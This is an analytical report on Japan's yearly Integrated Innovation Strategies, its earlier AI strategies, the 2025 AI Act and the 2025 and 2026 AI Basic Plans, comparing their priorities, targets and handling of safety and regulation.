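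One member of the AI Strategy Council accepted critics' point about weak enforcement but saw an advantage in it. The member argued that authorities often hesitate to use heavy penalties in unclear cases, so without penalties they might investigate sooner and companies might speak more freely. This is plausible for a company that cares about its reputation in Japan, but less convincing for an anonymous fraudster or a foreign developer with few Japanese customers. The government would need other laws to deal with them.

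Under the heading on proper conduct, the cabinet also told AISI to recruit specialists, develop testing tools and investigate AI security. In slides from July 2025, Japan's science minister listed AISI's work so far, including two guides from September 2024. One explains what to examine when evaluating an AI system, and the other covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

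The government would also apply the Hiroshima AI Process inside Japan, by writing guidelines in line with it and encouraging companies to follow them voluntarily. Each ministry would appoint a chief AI officer, and the Digital Agency would track how ministries used generative AI.

### What "safety" covers

The Japanese title in 2024 uses 安全・安心 ("safety and peace of mind"), a common phrase in government documents that covers public confidence as well as actual harm. In 2025 the cabinet instead put "responding to risks" in the title and used 適正性 (propriety or appropriateness) for the section on conduct. Safety is therefore one part of a wider subject that includes copyright, privacy and lawful behaviour.

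Most of the dangers in the three editions are misuse by criminals or propagandists, model errors, attackers exploiting AI or breaking into it, and leaks of private information. Bias received more attention in 2025, when ministers gave the examples of sex discrimination and the misuse of AI in staff appraisals.

The AI passages of the 2023 and 2024 editions and the 2025 policy text do not mention job losses. Yet the AI Strategy Council listed unemployment among seven risks in 2023, and the minister's slides of July 2025 include effects on employment. The omission fits the cabinet's long-standing view of AI as a remedy for a shortage of workers. That view does not account for people who could lose their jobs to AI before other employers need them.

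None of these passages discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The closest is the 2025 call for research on safe cooperation between people and AI, which ministers justified by the spread of agents and the possibility of AGI. Researchers could study loss of control under that heading, but the cabinet put the call next to liability for accidents, which suggests it was thinking mainly of more ordinary failures, such as a robot injuring a worker or an agent making a costly mistake.

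The government's experts took a broader view. Their interim report of February 2025, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ*, has a section on threats to life, systemic risks (where one failure spreads through a whole system, such as finance) and national security. In the edition four months later, ministers mentioned security mainly as a field for using AI and in terms of protecting AI systems from attack.

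### Talent, computing power, safety and law compared

The 2018, 2024 and 2025 editions show how the cabinet's commitments changed.

| Subject | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | First of four headings. Numerical targets for 2025 for training and hiring specialists and IT workers | Last of four subheadings on innovation. Teaching materials, school pilots and support for young researchers | Fifth of seven headings. Similar measures, plus training for people who manage data |
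| Computing power | No heading of its own | Under research and infrastructure, both within innovation. More computing for developers, and a start on Fugaku's successor | Under the first two headings. Shared facilities, and the new supercomputer in use by about 2030 |
| Safety | Third heading, as ethics and social acceptance. A set of principles by March 2019 | Second of three parts. Expertise at AISI, research on hallucination, action on false information | Fourth heading. Guidelines, testing tools at AISI and a chief AI officer in each ministry |
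| Legal rules | No heading of their own. The planned principles had no legal force | Under safety. A study of possible rules, starting that summer | Under several headings. Guidelines and guidance based on the AI Act, and a bill to amend the privacy law |

In the order of headings, talent dropped from first place to near the end, and computing power rose. This is weak evidence that the government had lost interest in training people, because the 2025 order came largely from the AI Act and the 2024 order resembled the ruling party's white paper. The cabinet had also moved the training targets into AI Strategy 2019, so it had less reason to repeat them in the yearly strategy.

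The length of the AI section is also a poor guide to AI's priority. The section filled seven pages in 2018, when AI was one of several priority fields, but about three in 2024, when AI was one of three headline policies for the whole government. In 2025 the AI section in the annex was more than twice as long as the passage at the front, so the length for that year depends on which of them a reader counts.

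Few of the commitments in 2024 and 2025 go further than promising to "promote" (推進する) or "consider" (検討する) something. A ministry that promises to promote something can count almost any activity as progress, and one that promises to consider it may end up doing nothing. The clearest commitments are the start of the legal study in summer 2024, the date for the supercomputer and the early submission of a bill on privacy. That bill was to address when developers need a person's consent to use their data, which could loosen the rules, and whether companies that break the rules should pay a financial penalty, which would tighten them.

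Spending would be stronger evidence, but the AI passages of 2023 and 2024 and the 2025 policy text contain no budget figures for AI. The 2023 edition gives a total for all science and technology, about 21.9 trillion yen from fiscal year 2021 to the initial budget for 2023, but the Cabinet Office did not say how much of that went to AI.

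## How do the yearly strategies relate to Japan's separate AI strategies and its AI law?

The government has also written separate plans for AI since 2017, and their relation to the yearly strategy has changed several times. In 2018 the cabinet used the yearly strategy to order a plan for AI. In 2019 ministers wrote the AI strategy first and took the yearly strategy's training targets from it. After 2022 the government wrote no new AI strategy until the AI Basic Plan of December 2025, which is now the main plan for AI.

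| Date | Document | Who adopted it | Link with the yearly strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | AI Technology Strategy | AI Technology Strategy Council | Came a year before the first edition |
| 17 August 2018 | Action plan for that strategy | AI Technology Strategy Council | The 2018 edition ordered it and supplied its measures |
| 11 June 2019 | AI Strategy 2019 | Promotion Council | Supplied the training targets of the 2019 edition |
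| 11 June 2021 | AI Strategy 2021 | Promotion Council | Held detail that the 2021 edition left out |
| 22 April 2022 | AI Strategy 2022 | Promotion Council | Still a foundation of policy in the 2023 edition |
| 23 December 2025 | First AI Basic Plan | Cabinet | Built on the AI part of the 2025 edition |
| 14 July 2026 | Second AI Basic Plan | Cabinet | The 2026 edition refers readers to the latest plan |

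### The 2017 strategy and its action plan

The AI Technology Strategy (人工知能技術戦略) of March 2017 named four priority fields: productivity, health and care, mobility, and information security. Its roadmap showed how AI would spread through industry in phases. Three public bodies, RIKEN, the communications institute NICT and the industrial institute AIST, were to lead the research. At first only the ministries of internal affairs, education and the economy ran the council's secretariat. In December 2017 the government added the Cabinet Office and the ministries responsible for hospitals, farms and construction to it.

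In June 2018 the cabinet ordered an action plan for the 2017 AI strategy because it had none. The council finished the plan (人工知能技術戦略実行計画) two months later. It could work quickly because it quoted the aims from that strategy and based the measures on the cabinet's 2018 Integrated Innovation Strategy. The council added a table giving each measure a goal, a deadline and the ministries in charge.

Some goals were precise. By fiscal year 2022, ten hospitals were to be running the planned "AI hospital" system, and doctors were to spend twice as long making eye contact with patients. By fiscal year 2023, building a machine learning model was to take a fifth of the time and cost. Other goals were easy to meet, such as holding a workshop or choosing a target. The council called the plan provisional and promised a full one.

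### AI Strategy 2019

The full plan was AI Strategy 2019, which the Promotion Council adopted ten days before the cabinet adopted that year's edition. It has four aims:

- Japan should train more people for the age of AI, relative to its population, than any other country, and attract talent from abroad.
- It should lead the world in applying AI to "real-world industries" such as medicine, farming and logistics.
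- It should develop the technology for a sustainable society that includes people of all backgrounds.
- It should lead an international network for AI research and education.

For the second aim, ministers suggested labour productivity as a measure. In 2017 an hour's work produced $47.50 in Japan, compared with $72.00 in the United States and $69.80 in Germany, after adjusting for prices. To catch up in about ten years, Japan would need productivity growth of more than 6% a year, before allowing for inflation. Ministers accepted that this would require extremely bold changes in Japan's industries, and that AI policy could bring about only part of them. They left online shopping and social media for later, which fits the cabinet's 2018 hope that Japan could win by using data from physical workplaces.

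The strategy also explains where the training targets for 2025 came from.

| Group | People per year | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| High school leavers with basic knowledge | About 1 million | Everyone who finishes high school |
| University and technical college graduates with beginner's skills | About 500,000 | Everyone who graduates, in any subject |
| Graduates able to apply AI in their own field | About 250,000 | Roughly all students of science, engineering, farming and medicine, plus 30% of those in the humanities and social sciences |
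| Experts | About 2,000 | The number of large companies, about 6,000 |
| Top experts | About 100 | The number of industries, about 500 |
| Working adults taking courses | About 1 million | A quarter of the workforce over ten years, minus new graduates |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people twice. The 250,000 are among the 500,000, and the 100 are among the 2,000. Most of the targets are based on the number of people passing through schools, universities and the workforce, not on a forecast of how many AI specialists employers would need. Even the target for experts is only loosely linked to demand, at one new expert a year for every three large companies. Japan could therefore have met every target and still had too many or too few specialists.

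### The 2021 and 2022 versions

AI Strategy 2021 mostly continued existing work. According to the Cabinet Office, the additions included research on explainable AI, rules for using AI in government, and simultaneous interpretation for the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. Officials would also consider training all national civil servants in AI within three years. They promised an entirely new strategy by the end of 2021, but the Promotion Council did not adopt it until April 2022.

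AI Strategy 2022 kept the four aims and developed the fifth, on imminent crises, which ministers had added in 2021. An early Cabinet Office draft divides this work into national emergencies, such as a major earthquake, and threats to the whole planet. It also covers the risk that rapid adoption of AI would create weaknesses attackers could exploit.

The other main change was a push for practical use. In its summary for ministers, the Cabinet Office made deep learning a priority because companies could use it widely, for example to recognise images and process language. It set five targets: more reliable AI, better data, more skilled people, more use in government, and combining AI with fields where Japan was strong. Officials themselves used TexTra, an AI translator from NICT, to draft the English version, the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022).

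### What the progress counts measure

The government checked AI Strategy 2019 by counting the measures that were on schedule. The Cabinet Office published these figures in June 2021.

| Field | On schedule, due by March 2020 | On schedule, due by March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 of 31 | 58 of 63 |
| Research | 11 of 16 | 33 of 35 |
| Practical use | 24 of 26 | 43 of 44 |
| Data infrastructure | 8 of 9 | 9 of 12 |
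| Digital government and smaller companies | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Ethics and other | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Total | 77 of 89 (87%) | 154 of 171 (90%) |

These scores could be high even though officials admitted that people could not yet fully feel the effects, because the scores measure whether ministries kept to their timetables. In the second year, delays were most common in digital government, support for smaller companies, and ethics, and a quarter of the measures on data were also late.

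In the scoring, a small guideline counts as much as a national research programme. Among the year's achievements, officials listed new educational software in 4,303 schools and an online AI course with 732 participants. Neither figure measures what anyone learned. Practical use scored highest of any field, at 98%, even though it was the field where the public would most expect to notice a difference.

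The count also leaves out measures with later deadlines, and the office that drafts the yearly strategy compiled it. Productivity, the indicator ministers had suggested in 2019, would have been a better test, along with surveys of how many companies used AI. Both change slowly and for many reasons, so they could not have given a conclusive answer after two years either.

### Was the yearly strategy the main statement on AI after 2022?

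By early 2023 there was pressure for another AI strategy. A draft white paper by the ruling Liberal Democratic Party opened with the case for a new strategy, citing the shock of ChatGPT. One expert had told the party that the new models would probably affect nearly all white-collar work.

The government set up the AI Strategy Council instead. The council's discussion paper of May 2023 was a provisional list of issues, and it did not bind any ministry because it was the work of outside experts. The cabinet gave much of the paper official force by drawing on it for the 2023 edition, but left out some points, such as unemployment.

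The AI part of the yearly strategy can therefore mostly be treated as the cabinet's main statement on AI from 2023 until the AI Basic Plan. This description fits 2023 least well, because the cabinet still named AI Strategy 2022 as a foundation of its policy. It fits better for 2024, when AI became a headline policy, and best for 2025, when the AI part prepared for the AI Basic Plan. Other cabinet plans covered some AI topics, such as the government's own use of AI.

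The yearly strategy had ranked above the stand-alone AI strategies since 2018, because only councils had adopted the stand-alone ones. After 2022, it also became the one with the newest content.

### From a study of rules to the AI Act

The AI Strategy Council and the study group that the cabinet had ordered in the 2024 edition issued their interim report in February 2025. They recommended relying on existing laws and voluntary action, and making new law only where these would not be enough. They wanted a law to strengthen central direction, require a national AI plan, and support government investigations of serious problems.

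The cabinet submitted a bill the same month, and the Diet passed it in May. The AI Act sets out the basic measures that the 2025 edition follows, and it also created the AI Strategic Headquarters (人工知能戦略本部). The prime minister leads the headquarters, and every minister is a member. The headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, and the cabinet adopts it under Article 18.

The law therefore changed more for the government than for companies. Before 2025, ministers could let an AI strategy lapse without replacing it, as they did after 2022, but the law now requires them to have a plan. In September 2025 the headquarters set up a committee of ministries to carry out the plan and a panel of experts to advise on it.

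### The AI Basic Plan and its revision

The first AI Basic Plan, subtitled "Japan's revival through trustworthy AI", aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its measures fall under four headings: using AI, developing it, governing it, and adapting society to it. These cover much the same topics as the seven headings of the 2025 edition. For example, the plan puts research and computing facilities under development, and proper conduct and international cooperation under governance.

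The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributed this to the rapid advance of AI and reported that the draft stressed cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The Cabinet Office's official translation, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), describes AI agents as a matter of national strength.

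The second plan keeps several ideas from the yearly strategies. One of its four principles, promoting innovation while responding to risk, has almost the same wording in Japanese as the title of the AI part of the 2025 strategy. That principle also cites the Social Principles of 2019, though ministers now plan to reconsider their contents. The plan revives the earlier hope of using Japanese workplace data, making it a priority for "physical AI" and "vertical AI", meaning systems built for one industry or kind of work.

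Other parts are new. Ministers want "AI sovereignty" so that Japan does not depend too heavily on any one country or company. They also discuss the effect of AI agents on jobs, which the recent AI passages do not cover, and promise to study where AI replaces workers and where it assists them.

The Japanese draft of the second plan also cites a government assumption that public and private investment up to fiscal year 2040 will total 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI and 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI. These figures are not budget commitments.

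The headquarters will monitor progress against benchmarks. If it chooses benchmarks that track results, they could show more than the number of measures completed. The cabinet intends to revise the plan every year for now.

### The 2026 edition of the yearly strategy

The cabinet adopted the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2026 on the same day as the second AI Basic Plan, as the Daiwa Institute of Research noted in a July 2026 study of the two most recent editions. According to its minutes, the Promotion Council approved the text by circulating papers, without a meeting.

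This edition is the first under the seventh Science Basic Plan, which runs from fiscal year 2026 to 2030. CSTI's *諮問第54号「統合イノベーション戦略2026について」に対する答申（案）* (2026), the draft that went to CSTI four days earlier, covers 17 important fields of technology. One is "AI and advanced robots", which is also one of six that the government will support from basic research to practical use.

The short AI entry in the 2026 strategy refers readers to the latest AI Basic Plan for the most important measures and names physical AI and vertical AI as the current top priorities. The 2025 strategy had instead supplied the groundwork for the plan.

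The yearly strategy still has a substantial section on AI for scientific research. The government wants 3,000 examples of such research within three years, more than 3,000 researchers with advanced AI skills within five years, and at least ten times as much shared computing power for this work by fiscal year 2030. Readers interested in AI in laboratories therefore need the yearly strategy, but the AI Basic Plan is a better starting point for safety or regulation.

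In the second AI Basic Plan, the cabinet promises to coordinate with related plans, naming the Science Basic Plan and the government's plan for a digital society as examples. It does not name the Integrated Innovation Strategy, but the promise covers it.

Japan has also returned to drafting separate strategies for parts of AI. On 10 July 2026 the headquarters released an interim draft of a vertical AI strategy that lists 19 fields for intensive support, including drug development and police work, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026).

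### Criticism and the government's reasons

Critics of Japan's approach point to low investment in AI and low use of it, and ministers largely accept this. Their second AI Basic Plan says Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries on both measures up to 2025, although AI use was rising quickly in large companies. Ministers treat this as a reason to promote AI more. It is also a poor result for eight years of strategies meant to help Japan catch up, though the gap might have been wider without them. The gap is little evidence of how well the AI Act works, because the Act dates only from 2025.

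Heavy AI regulation cannot explain the gap either, since Japan had almost no rules written specifically for AI in those years. The government attributes the gap partly to developers' uncertainty about how older laws apply to them. As one remedy, it promised a bill to amend the privacy law, but the Diet had not yet passed the bill when officials drafted the second plan. The bill would let developers use personal data without consent for AI development that counts as compiling statistics, and would introduce financial penalties for breaking the conditions.

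Another criticism is that voluntary measures are too weak. The government answers that fixed rules would soon be out of date. In the second plan's chapter on governance, ministers add that the state cannot make AI trustworthy through rules alone, because companies and other bodies hold much of the knowledge. This is a good argument for sharing information but a weaker one for having no penalties, since a company has least reason to volunteer information that would damage it.

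Ministers have responded to some of the criticism. They plan to investigate more quickly under the AI Act, make AISI much stronger and have it evaluate advanced models for threats to national security, and continuously review the Act. They have not promised to add penalties.

In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft of the second plan, and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the government's guidelines on the proper use of AI. The objection matters because voluntary measures depend on companies' cooperation. But a month would have been hard to fit into the timetable, because the cabinet adopted the plan 25 days after the government released the draft.
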